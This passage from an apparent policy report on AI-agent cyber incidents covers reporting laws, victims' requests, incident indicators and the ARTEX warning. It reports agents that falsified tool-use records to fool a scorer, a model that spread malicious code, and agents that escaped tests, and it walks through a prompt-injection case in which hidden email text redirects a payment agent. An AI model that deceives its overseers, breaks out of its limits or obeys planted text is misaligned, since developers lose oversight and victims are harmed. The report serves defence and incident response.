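| CIRCIA, the US law on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure | Not yet in effect | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours for an incident and 24 for a payment, to CISA |

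SB 53 covers loss of control only where it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. An incident without injuries can still qualify if a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring and this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. Lawyers could argue about whether the Hugging Face attack qualified, because the agents falsified records of their tool use but were mostly trying to fool a scoring program. The Medicare breach would almost certainly not qualify on OpenAI's account of it. New York's shorter deadline would not matter for an incident outside the definition.

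The **EU rules** cover more kinds of harm and apply whether or not anyone instructed the agent. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach fits the summer's incidents best. However, the AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran an unreleased model in a test, so a developer could argue that it didn't have to report the attack.

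**CIRCIA** should apply whether the intruder is a person or an agent, because its definition of an incident depends on harm to information or systems "without lawful authority". But the organisation that suffers the incident is the one that has to report it. A developer whose agent attacks a power company would not have to report the attack under this law unless the developer had also suffered a covered incident. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) gives CISA's estimate that its 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations.

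CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review had not finished by 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027, though its final terms could differ from the proposal. Until then, federal civilian agencies must report cyber incidents under existing rules, and CISA encourages everyone else to report voluntarily. Its new reporting form includes questions about malware, hacking, social engineering and insiders. A victim that suspects an AI agent should say so in its description of the incident, in case none of the form's categories fits.

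All these deadlines depend in some way on what the company knows. A company that never searches its old transcripts may never discover an incident and never have to report one. The companies that searched in 2026 drew criticism for what they found, which gives others a reason not to look. Legislators could reduce that incentive by requiring regular searches as well as reports.

A deployer such as the invoice company doesn't develop frontier models, so SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's general-purpose model rules don't apply to it. Its duties come mainly from contracts and data protection law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that controls personal data normally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the invoice agent emails one sole trader's bank details to another supplier, that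 deadline may apply even though nobody hacked the company.

The Vanguard USA reports that a US Senate bill would give the Pentagon's big AI suppliers 72 hours to report security incidents. Governments can also sue without a reporting law. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that California and about a dozen other states have done so. California's complaint of 17 November accuses OpenAI of testing highly capable hacking models without proper oversight, seeks civil penalties and refers to the Hugging Face attack.

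### When another company's agent gets in

An organisation that receives an email like the one to Services Australia should first confirm that it is genuine by calling a number on the sender's official website. A criminal could send a fake notice to obtain logs or persuade staff to install a "fix". Meanwhile, staff can preserve their own logs and revoke any credentials the notice mentions, because neither step requires trusting the sender.

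Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026), a law firm's guide, recommends keeping all communications with people who report flaws and avoiding reflexive legal threats, which discourage honest reports. That advice concerns outside security researchers, but it also suits a victim's first call with an AI company, because the victim needs the company's records and can decide later whether to sue.

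The victim should ask for:

- **Times and traces:** when the agent first and last touched the victim's systems, with the time zone, and every network address and account it used.
- **The way in:** the exact flaw or credential, so that staff can close it and check whether anyone else has used it.
- **Everything the agent did:** each command and its result, including failed attempts and any files, accounts or scheduled jobs it left behind.
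- **What it took:** a list of copied data and credentials, where the copies are now, which people or agents have seen them, and whether any have entered training data.
- **Current status:** whether the agent and others like it are still running, and how the operator confirmed that they have stopped.
- **The agent's background:** its task and instructions, model version, permissions and safeguards, and its messages to other agents.
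- **The operator's timeline:** when it first learned of the incident, whom else it has told, and when it plans to publish.
- **Preservation:** a written promise to keep the evidence, followed by supervised deletion of the victim's data once investigators and courts no longer need it.

The operator may refuse to hand over full trajectories because they contain trade secrets or other victims' data. A reasonable compromise is for the operator to provide the parts that concern the victim and let an independent investigator check that nothing relevant is missing. The victim should compare what it receives with its own logs.

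The two sides should also agree on when to publish. Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before the government was ready, according to Information Age. A victim may need a day or two to close the flaw and prepare staff for questions, but it shouldn't be able to postpone publication indefinitely if other organisations are exposed to the same attack.

A victim that discovers the intrusion on its own may not know whose agent was responsible. It can report the intrusion to the national cyber security centre and ask the company that hosts the source address to preserve its records and pass on a message. It can also send the times and addresses to the security contacts at the main AI developers and ask them to search their logs.

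The victim should also inform its insurer early. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, finds that typical cyber insurance covers unauthorised access whether a person or software is responsible, and that few insurers have yet excluded AI attacks. Such a policy may pay for incident response, data recovery and lost business. The operator's cyber policy may not cover damage its agent does to others, so a promise to pay the victim's costs is more credible if the operator can show how it would fund them.

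## Why AI companies would share threat intelligence, and why they hesitate

After an incident, operators notify the people affected. They could also warn companies that haven't been affected yet, including competitors, but the sender bears the burden of such a warning while others get most of the benefit. Few laws require these warnings, so AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether to send them.

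### The case for sharing

Supporters of sharing make four claims:

1. Many companies run agents on the same few models and tools, so a weakness at one company probably exists at others.
2. An attacker who loses an account with one AI provider can move to another.
3. An agent's failure often has no patch and no vulnerability number, so existing warning systems miss it.
4. Near-misses teach the most, but companies don't publish them.

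Two co-founders of AIUC, a company that insures AI agents, make the point about common weaknesses in SC Media. They give no figures, but events in 2026 support them. Mythos 5 tried to spread malicious code both in one of Anthropic's tests and in the British institute's exercise. Irregular, an outside evaluator, mistakenly left agents online in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests. If either company had noticed sooner and told the other, the other could have checked its own tests.

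The evidence that attackers move between providers is less direct, because it concerns spam and fake accounts. In *The Abuse Sharing Economy*, Thomas, Amira and colleagues pooled two weeks of abuse reports from six Google services in April 2015, covering 45 million network addresses. On average, a service could have blocked 14% of its abusive traffic by using the other services' reports. But 62% of the abusive addresses also carried legitimate traffic, so blocking them would have shut out many innocent users. Two thirds of the addresses were abusive for only a day, which leaves little time to pass on a warning.

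These results show attackers using the same machines against several services, not moving to a new service after a ban. An attacker may not need a provider, since anyone can download a model such as GLM-5.2 and run it without an account that someone could close. Sharing information about banned users would probably slow some attackers but not stop the most capable ones.

When someone finds a flaw in ordinary software, the maker issues a patch and a public catalogue gives the flaw a number, so users can look up whether it affects them. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that this doesn't work for an agent that finds and uses access it shouldn't have, as Muncaster reports in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026). The July case partly supports his argument. OpenAI could report the flaw in Artifactory to JFrog in the usual way, but it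 had no comparable way to warn other developers that agents were using a package server as a message board, or that training had rewarded workarounds.

Krell expects near-misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. For example, an agent at OpenAI tried and failed to get online on 8 May, and the public heard about it only after the attack on Hugging Face. It is harder to test whether near-misses teach more than full incidents, but they are likely to be more numerous, and they leave no victim with a reason to sue. However, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, a 2026 paper, warns that collecting reports doesn't produce learning by itself. Somebody has to work out the causes and look for patterns, and AI safety researchers have only begun to do this.

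### Reasons to hold back

A detailed warning can show attackers what to do. If a company publishes the hidden text that hijacked its invoice agent, criminals can copy it. But a warning without details may be useless. Vasek and Moore (2012), in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, reported hacked websites to the people responsible for them and found that reports with minimal descriptions worked about as well as no report. The usual compromise is to send full details privately to those who can fix the problem, and to publish only the general pattern until they do. This is harder when no complete fix exists, as with a model that still sometimes follows planted instructions.

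Companies also fear for their reputation and worry about lawsuits. According to *Controlled Data Sharing for Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting* (2015), sharing may help competitors, reveal negligence or expose private data. Companies respond by sharing only within small trusted circles, which take a long time to set up. AI companies have good reason to worry about lawsuits, since California's November complaint against OpenAI refers to the Hugging Face attack. California might well have sued regardless of what OpenAI disclosed, but other companies' lawyers will have noticed that the complaint mentions the attack.

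AIUC's co-founders recommend anonymous reporting. That should protect deployers, because a report about an invoice agent could have come from any of thousands of companies. It protects large developers much less, since only a few companies could have written a report about a thousand agents escaping from a test. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends replacing free text with categories broad enough that each contains many reports. This hides the sender better but removes the sort of detail that made Vasek and Moore's notices work.

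**Free-riding** is a problem even when a report carries no legal risk. In a hypothetical sharing group of 21 companies, writing up an incident costs the sender €10,000 in staff and legal time and saves each of the other 20 companies €2,000. The others save €40,000 in total, but the sender gets none of it, so a company that considers only its own finances will read reports and never write one. If the group requires every member to contribute one report a year, each company spends €10,000 and receives 20 reports that save it €40,000.

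The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme had no effective rule of this kind. CISA runs the programme, which lets companies and agencies exchange indicators of compromise for free. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that only 2 of 188 participants shared any indicators in 2017, and 9 of 252 in 2018 (*DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act*, 2020).

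Such a programme can be fragile. The number of indicators fell from 9.9 million in 2021 to about 800,000 in 2022, after one federal participant stopped contributing. It rose above 10 million in 2024, but one company supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants, according to DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). Meanwhile, the number of non-federal participants fell from 252 in 2020 to 87.

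A duty to contribute could lower the quality of shared intelligence, because members may send worthless reports to meet it. Quality is already poor in many public sources. *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) analysed about six million records from ten such sources and found errors in 19% of the data on attackers. Only 0.09% of the indicators came with a rule that software could use to detect an attack. In the 2020 review of the government's programme, 11 of the 17 participants who gave feedback complained that indicators lacked the context needed to act on them.

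Strict filtering can discard the most useful reports along with the bad ones. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) studied a volunteer group of more than 4,000 members who collected web addresses that criminals used in COVID-19 scams. The group's automated check relied on an existing scanning service and had a high threshold, so many of the members' own finds never reached the published list. Most of the list came from sources the industry already had. Less than 4% of it concerned COVID-19, but that part was the most original, since only 25% of those addresses were already in existing systems, compared with 58% of the whole list. A group that deals only with AI agents might also find threats that general lists miss, provided that a person reads the reports that existing tools don't recognise.

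A warning also may not apply to the company that receives it. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, harness, tools and instructions, and changing the model alone can matter a great deal. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions far less often than Mythos 5 did. The sender can reduce this problem by sharing a test that others can run on their own agents. The invoice company, for example, could send a fake invoice, a set of purchase orders and a description of the wrong payment. The recipient would need time to run the test, but it would learn how often its own agent makes the mistake.

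Large laboratories could use a sharing group to shut out competitors, for instance by keeping early warnings to themselves or setting rules that only a big company can afford to follow. This could also raise antitrust problems. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) promises that no single vendor will control the findings of a new exchange for AI incidents. However, Cybersecurity Dive pointed out in August that two large laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not members of the alliance behind the exchange, although both had incidents that other companies could learn from.

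### The aviation comparison

The Linux Foundation and AIUC's co-founders both cite NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model. It grew out of a near-miss in 1974, when a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood air traffic control and almost hit a mountain. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board (NASA, 2021). United had already warned its own pilots about the danger, and somebody had notified the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, but NASA says there was no accepted way to get the warning to other airlines.

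The reporting system opened in April 1976. Its newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*, lists four principles: the system is voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent. The FAA pays for the system and offers people who report some immunity from penalties, though not for crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. The reports go to NASA, which removes identifying details before anyone else uses them. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, the FAA chose NASA because NASA had no power to regulate or punish anyone. Pilots could therefore admit mistakes without giving evidence to the agency that licenses them.

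AI companies lack several of the conditions that made this work:

| Aviation | AI agents |
|---|---|
| Individual pilots and controllers report, and a pilot's own life depends on safe flights | Companies would usually report, and much of the harm falls on outsiders |
| One regulator can waive the penalty that pilots fear most | Companies fear lawsuits, lost customers and several governments at once |
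| Many thousands of people could have written a given report | Only a few developers could have written some reports |
| Crews follow common procedures in similar aircraft | Harnesses, tools and permissions differ from one company to the next |

AI also lacks aviation's institutions. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that AI incident databases cover many industries and lack specialist investigators like aviation's. *Beyond Training* (2026) considers it essential to keep airlines, regulators and investigators separate, because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them. Aviation's record also doesn't show how much reporting improved safety. *From Incidents to Insights* credits shared databases with much of the improvement, but aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades.

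Still, governments could create some of these conditions. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that EU aviation law makes reporting mandatory, requires identifying details to be removed, and protects the person reporting from punishment. A similar law for AI could protect near-miss reports while still letting victims sue over an actual break-in. It would need to protect employees as well as companies, since the engineer who dismissed an alert may know the most about what went wrong.

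### Whether sharing reduces harm

The best evidence comes from cases where someone told one organisation about one specific problem. In Vasek and Moore's experiment, 32% of the websites spreading malware were clean within a day of a detailed notice, compared with 13% of those that received no notice. After 16 days the figures were 62% and 45%, or about one additional clean website for every six notices. A second notice from a different source made no difference.

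*Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup* describes a later randomised experiment that compared notices from an individual, a university and a well-known anti-malware organisation. Detailed notices again increased clean-up, but there was no evidence that the sender's reputation mattered. A small company's detailed notices may therefore work as well as those from a better-known sender.

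*Remedying Web Hijacking* (Li, Ho and colleagues, 2016) followed 760,935 website hijackings over a year. Sites whose managers were contacted directly were over 50% more likely to be cleaned up, and their infections were at least 62% shorter. This was a measurement study, so some of the difference may come from the kind of manager who can be contacted, but the results agree with those of the experiments.

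Sharing data in bulk has a weaker record. Between 2010 and 2015, the nonprofit StopBadware gave 41 organisations, mostly web hosts, lists of more than 28,000 malicious web addresses. *Measuring the Impact of Sharing Abuse Data with Web Hosting Providers* (Vasek, Weeden and Moore, 2016) found that the hosts cleaned up the listed addresses and that attackers were less likely to compromise them again. But a single delivery of data did not reliably make hosts better at handling later malware, as some improved and others got worse.

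There is even less evidence that joining a sharing group protects a company. Health-ISAC's *We found in almost every case* claims that almost none of the companies that suffered a data breach were members. Health-ISAC wants to recruit members, and companies that join probably spend more on security anyway, so the claim can't show that membership prevented breaches.

None of these studies involved AI agents. A website owner can delete malware as soon as a notice arrives, but a company that learns of unwanted behavior in a model it uses may have to wait for the developer to retrain it. Sharing should help most when the recipient can act immediately, such as by revoking a key, closing a network route or running a test. AI companies that want early results should therefore start with detailed warnings about specific problems and leave large databases until later.

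### The open letter of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, more than 100 organisations published an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face. They warn that AI-enabled attacks will become much more widespread and sophisticated within months, and they list what each group should do:

- **Every organisation** should make cyber defence an immediate priority for its leaders and fix its most dangerous weaknesses.
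- **Security companies** should share threat intelligence and tested playbooks, and help critical infrastructure operators use AI for defence.
- **Governments** should strengthen the existing channels for threat intelligence, pay for defence at essential services that can't afford it, and punish attackers.
- **Leading AI companies** should give defenders money, training and access to models, make agents' identities traceable, and share tools, playbooks and threat assessments.

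The letter doesn't bind anyone to do these things. The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that the letter contains no specific sums of money. The letter also sets no deadlines and names nobody to check progress, although the signatories suggest that security companies measure how many organisations they protect and how quickly they contain attacks.

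The letter is weakest on sharing between AI companies. The signatories want leading developers to send threat assessments to governments, security partners and open-source maintainers, but they don't mention other developers. They also don't ask developers to report their own control incidents or near-misses, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed break-ins by their models a month earlier. Meta, which had a similar incident, and every Chinese developer are missing from the list of signatories published by OpenAI.

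Many of the signatories sell AI security products. Hospitals and water utilities do need better defences, so this doesn't make the signatories' advice wrong. But giving customers tools is commercially much easier than telling a competitor about a failure.

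## What to share: indicators of compromise and their equivalents for AI

File hashes, network addresses and domain names are the easiest traces of an attack to share, because software can compare millions of them in seconds and they usually reveal little about the victim. But they go out of date much sooner than the attacker's tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs).

### Why ordinary indicators expire

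Even official lists include old indicators. In May 2025, CISA and the FBI published indicators for LummaC2, a program that steals data, from infections dating back to November 2023. An 18-month-old file hash can still reveal an old infection, but a rented IP address that old probably belongs to someone else.

Shivam's *ARTEX explained* reports that about four months after the attack tool ARTEX became public, the security company Check Point counted 2,557 servers that had hosted its dashboard, of which 1,608 were still publicly reachable. More than a third of the servers on the list were therefore already doubtful as indicators of compromise, although some of them may have moved behind a firewall.

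An agent can also change its infrastructure during an attack without waiting for its human operator. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) lists cases in which attackers using ARTEX created login keys and reserved new network addresses in the cloud. Fastly reports that organisations that cleaned up only part of a break-in were compromised again within hours, because the agents recreated deleted accounts and returned through a second flaw. If a warning takes six hours to reach other companies, it gives them up to 18 hours of protection against an attacker who keeps each address for a day, but none against an agent that changes address every hour.

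Some malware gets its malicious commands from a language model instead of carrying them in its file. LameHug, which Ukraine's computer emergency team reported in July 2025, contained only task descriptions in ordinary language. It sent them to a model through Hugging Face, and the model wrote the commands. A MITRE engineer explained in Infosecurity Magazine that a scan of the file would find no malicious payload. A hash still catches an identical copy, but the task descriptions and the unexpected calls to a model provider are better indicators to share.

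Blocking old or shared addresses can also hurt innocent people. One group of attackers hides its traffic among traffic from home routers and commercial proxies, so F5's *QTFY Threat Group Exploits Log4Shell, Ivanti, and BeyondTrust Vulnerabilities* advises defenders to check each indicator before blocking addresses broadly.

### Traces specific to AI

AI systems leave other traces that companies could exchange. The table describes five kinds in general terms.

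| Kind | How software matches it | What evades it | What triggers it wrongly | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompt | Exact text, typical phrases or similar meaning | Rewording, translation, splitting the text | Articles that quote attacks; urgent but honest emails | Anything else in the conversation |
| Tampered model file or dataset | File hash or similarity to a known bad copy | Saving or training it again | Harmless models built from the same original | Which models a company uses |
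| Poisoned tool or add-on | Name, version, publisher, hash | A new name; fetching instructions after installation | Clean versions of the same tool | A company's suppliers |
| Account misuse | Sign-up and payment details, timing, repeated tasks | New accounts, stolen keys, self-hosted models | Authorised security testers; shared offices | Customers' identities and conversations |
| Sequence of agent actions | Rules about the order and speed of tool calls | Slowing down, reordering, using several agents | Ordinary automation; authorised tests | How a business works internally |

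Nobody has published reliable false-alarm rates for most of these indicators. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways of matching AI-specific traces but gives no measured error rates.

**Prompts** are hard to match because an attacker can say the same thing in many ways. With an ordinary hash, changing one letter produces a completely different result. Krawczyk and colleagues describe "deep hashing", which gives similar items similar binary codes. Software then counts the positions where two codes differ, which is called the Hamming distance. For example, 10110010 and 10110110 differ in one position out of eight, so the two items are probably related. Allowing a larger distance catches more reworded attacks but also flags more legitimate emails.

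Test collections can make such a detector look better than it is. One collection that Krawczyk and colleagues list has 5,000 prompts, 40% of them attacks. A detector that caught 95% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of the other prompts would raise 1,900 true alarms and 30 false ones. In real email, where attacks are rare, most of its alarms would be false, as in the earlier monitoring example. The largest collection on their list, with 602,000 samples, has a worse problem because no labels show which samples are attacks.

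Investigators can also find prompts on attackers' machines or other machines they have used. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor leave prompt logs, and Cisco Talos has collected many to study misuse. These logs are good evidence of what somebody wanted an agent to do. An innocent employee's log may contain customer data, passwords and unfinished plans, so a company should share only the relevant lines.

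**Model files** are easier to check when the danger is ordinary malware. Krawczyk and colleagues list hashes for four malicious files from two Hugging Face repositories, so anyone can check a downloaded file for an exact match. A backdoor in a model's weights is harder to recognise because there may be no suspicious code. Similarity to a backdoored model isn't proof either, since thousands of harmless models may share an ancestor with it. Companies should test near matches and automatically remove only exact ones.

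**Poisoned tools**, such as the malicious package that Mythos 5 published on PyPI, usually have a name and version that software can match. Matching fails if a tool is clean when installed and downloads harmful instructions later, so a record should also describe what the tool does when it runs.

Indicators of **account misuse** reveal more about people than other indicators do. Between 3 October and 5 November 2026, Amazon ran decoys that imitated AI model services and captured requests from attackers' agents. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* reports that in the largest ARTEX campaign Amazon saw, attackers used stolen keys to AI models to search for more keys. A shared list of the accounts behind those requests would have included the theft victims. Replacing email addresses with hashes gives little protection, because a recipient can hash its own customer list and look for matches.

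**Action sequences** should last longest, since they describe a method. A rule might flag a new key that tests dozens of its own permissions within seconds and then creates another key. But many companies couldn't supply the evidence for such a rule. In a survey by the security company Palo Alto Networks, 40% of organisations had been unable to reconstruct an agent's actions, and 53% of engineers recorded agents' actions under their own identities (Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026)). In those engineers' logs, the agent's steps would be hard to tell apart from the person's.

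False alarms also multiply when companies share a rule. If a rule wrongly flags one email in 1,000, a company that receives 1,000 emails a week has about one false alarm to check each week, and 500 similar companies have about 500 between them. The sender should first test the rule on its own harmless traffic and include the result when it shares the rule.

### ATLAS as a vocabulary and STIX as a format

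Two companies can describe the same attack so differently that neither recognises the other's report. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, maintains two catalogues that give attackers' methods standard names and numbers. ATT&CK covers attacks on ordinary computer systems, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI. In both, a tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage, such as stealing credentials, and a technique is a way of achieving it.

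ATLAS has expanded quickly to include agents. An October 2025 update added 14 agent-related techniques, and by November the catalogue had 84 techniques under 16 tactics, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. MITRE (2026) reported in May that one project had contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that ATLAS had moved to monthly releases. A record should therefore state which ATLAS version it uses, because the recipient's software may not recognise newer techniques.

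The shared names also let companies compare attacks. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to ATLAS and looked for techniques that attackers repeatedly had to use. Blocking one of these "chokepoints" could stop several attacks at once, which sharing addresses can't do.

Neither catalogue fully describes what agents do. ATLAS lists adversaries' methods, so it has no natural category for an agent that breaks its limits without an attacker. Anthropic says ATT&CK doesn't yet cover an agent that links the stages of an attack together and decides what to do next. Such an agent made a 2025 espionage campaign dangerous, and Anthropic gave the campaign its highest risk score. The campaign used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers did, so a plain list of techniques would not have shown the danger.

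STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a standard format that lets one company's software read another's records without a person retyping them. A STIX file, or bundle, contains objects, such as indicators and attack methods, and the links between them. CISA, for instance, offered the LummaC2 indicators as STIX files. MITRE has issued ATLAS in STIX 2.1 and based its AI incident records on the format. In *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024) wanted those records to cover the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected.

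STIX 2.1 can describe an email, or a piece of software and its version, but it has no standard object for an agent's permissions or for the safeguard that failed. A sender can add custom fields for these, though the recipient's software may ignore them.

### A sample record

In this invented case, the invoice company finds hidden text in a supplier's email. The text told the agent to pay an invoice under another supplier's order. The company replays the agent's decision and writes the record below.

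| Field | Entry | Fit with STIX 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Hidden email text redirects a payment agent to the wrong order | Standard |
| Version and dates | Version 2; seen 9 to 13 November 2026; review by 13 February 2027 | Standard |
| Observed behaviour | The agent read an invoice email, searched for an order named in invisible text, and requested payment under it. It did this three times, and one payment went through. | Free text |
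| Delivery | A reply in an existing email thread, sent from a real supplier's hijacked account | Partly standard |
| Technique | Indirect prompt injection, with the ATLAS number and version | Standard link |
| Affected harness | Product name and version; it passes invisible text to the model | Name and version only |
| Model and permissions | Model version; can read email, search all orders and pay up to €5,000 | Permissions need a custom field |
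| Failed safeguard | The email filter checked only visible text, and the payment software compared amounts but not suppliers | Custom field |
| Safeguard that worked | A daily payment limit blocked the other two requests | Custom field |
| Confidence | High that the text caused the payments: 31 wrong payments in 50 replays with it, 2 in 50 without it. Low on who planted it. | One score from 0 to 100 |
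| Known false alarms | A rule for invisible text flagged 6 of 2,000 honest emails, all newsletters | Free text |
| Suggested test | Connect the agent to a fake bank. Send 50 harmless emails whose invisible text names a test order. Count how often the agent uses that order and whether the payment software refuses. | Free text or attachment |
| Handling mark | TLP:AMBER | Standard |
| Contact | Security lead, with a number that someone answers at weekends | Standard |

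The two statements of confidence matter because the company is sure about the mechanism but knows almost nothing about the attacker, and a single score would hide that difference. The suggested test is for recipients with a different harness.

The company's internal file contains much more. Removing the rest protects people but takes away some of the record's value.

| Internal file | Shared version | What recipients lose |
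|---|---|---|
| Supplier's name and email address | "A real supplier's hijacked account" | The supplier's other customers can't tell that they are at risk |
| Exact hidden text | A description and a harmless test | They can't search old emails for the same words |
| The attacker's bank account | Nothing | They can't block payments to it |
| Times to the second | Dates | They can't easily match the attack to their own network logs |
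| Full trajectory | A short account of the steps | They can't check whether the sender misunderstood the cause |
| Clerk's name | "A clerk" | Nothing |

The company can recover some of this value by sending details to the people who need them. It should tell the supplier, which can warn its other customers, and give the bank account number to its own bank and the police. It could also offer the exact text to other companies' security teams on request. Hiding the harness name too would make the sender harder to identify, but recipients would not know which product to check.

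The hidden text could also hijack an AI agent that the recipient uses to read incoming reports. Security staff write dangerous web addresses with brackets around the dots so that nobody opens them by accident, as the FBI did in its ARTEX notice. Prompts have no equally simple convention. The sender can put the text in a separate encoded file with a warning, and the recipient should open it only with tools that can't take any action.

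### The Traffic Light Protocol

The TLP:AMBER mark in the sample record comes from the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how far recipients may share information. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the protocol.

| Label | Who may see the information | When the invoice company might use it |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | Naming the hijacked supplier on a call while the attack continues |
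| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | Sending the exact hidden text |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and those of the organisation's clients who need it | Sending the sample record |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | Describing the method after the harness maker has a fix |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Publishing general advice |

The labels rely on trust rather than law or encryption, so a sender that needs an enforceable promise also needs a contract. They also cover only who may see a record. A recipient of an AMBER record might paste it into an outside AI service or add it to training data without thinking of either as disclosure. Senders should state whether they allow these uses, especially when the record contains personal data or a working attack.

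A strict label can also keep the warning from people who need it. If the company had marked the sample record RED, the security manager who heard it on a call couldn't have passed it to the engineer who runs the agent.

### The ARTEX warning of November 2026

A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX in July 2026 as a tool for authorised security tests. Criminals and state-backed groups were using it by August. The developer withdrew it on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version stayed in circulation. Between 30 October and 6 November, Google, Check Point and Microsoft all described attacks that used it.

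The FBI published its notice on 13 November and marked it TLP:CLEAR, which NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* explains meant that anyone could share it without restriction. The notice included indicators of compromise, and a researcher released free detection rules for ARTEX, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. The table that maps ARTEX's behaviour to ATT&CK, stage by stage, will stay useful longer than the rest, because defenders can look for the same behaviour whichever address it comes from. For example, attackers using ARTEX ran checks of less than a second each to find out what a stolen cloud key could do, sent more than 500 requests to look for hidden web pages, and listed the Windows machines that lacked a particular security product.

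The FBI used ATT&CK for this because the targets were mostly ordinary systems. The FBI also named the AI models that ARTEX can use. Chinese models were the most common, and DeepSeek's Flash family ranked first because it was cheap and capable and had no observable safeguards against requests that attackers presented as security tests. Closing accounts at American AI companies would therefore have stopped only some of the attackers.

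The notice also shows how mistakes spread. One version states that an attack on customers of ConnectWise, a backup provider, "enabled access" to more than 2,250 other organisations' systems, and Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* repeated this wording. But the text that Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted on 19 November refers only to attempted sign-ins. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised organisations, iAfrica reports, so the stronger wording may have overstated the damage by a factor of up to 14. The notice's table also gives one ATT&CK technique as T11558.003, with an extra digit. A person would probably understand it, but software looking for T1558.003 would find no match. Senders can correct or withdraw a STIX record under the same identifier, but they can't correct PDF copies that recipients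 have already saved.

Some readers also misunderstood the timing. TRT Haber's *FBI* reports that, after a series of seemingly unrelated outages, the FBI had to explain that the warning was a week old. It adds that an official saw no sign that ARTEX had caused the outages.

Four days after the notice, more than 800 security chiefs, incident responders and researchers met in an emergency session. On 25 November, the Cloud Security Alliance published *The Third Wave*, a briefing based partly on that session. Participants added lessons that weren't obvious from a list of techniques. Attackers had come in through forgotten systems, sign-up and password-reset pages, and keys exposed in public code, and had planted markers meant to convince a defender's AI that the intrusion was an authorised test. In its summary of the briefing, Fastly warns that detection tied to one tool goes out of date quickly,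 since versions of ARTEX already differ and no central copy remains, and recommends decoys instead.

The briefing came twelve days after the notice, which is quick for a document that draws on so many people but slow compared with an attack that takes three hours. Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos called the government's response late. He told Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, that if the FBI sees the same attack at three companies, the fourth should hear about it while it can still act. He wants warnings to cover what to look for, what to do first and whom to call. Another executive in the same article asked for detection rules that small organisations can load into tools they already own. In its notice, the FBI explained well what to look for and asked victims to send back technical traces of their own.

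It is too early to tell whether the warning prevented attacks. CISA issued its own alert on 30 November, and the FBI began a 90-day awareness campaign the same day. Otto (2026), in *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools*, reports that recent breaches at the CIA, the Treasury Department and the College Board have been linked to ARTEX. Some of those breaches may have begun before the warning, and nobody can count any attacks it stopped, so the breaches don't prove that it failed.

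The briefing also shows how openness can help attackers. One responder paused an attack for about 18 hours by changing a website's replies to tell the attacker's model that its activity was unauthorised. Other defenders can now try this, but attackers can also read about it and instruct their agents to ignore such messages. Help Net Security reports that the contributors expect defenders will need to change their deception methods as attack tools change. Methods that rely on surprise would probably work for longer if shared under TLP:AMBER, while advice to find forgotten systems and replace exposed keys remains just as useful when attackers read it.

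## Channels for sharing and how each one works

As of December 2026, AI companies can share threat intelligence through several channels, most of them American. The channels differ in who may join and what they accept, and none appears to have published figures on how much harm it has prevented.

### The Frontier Model Forum's private agreement

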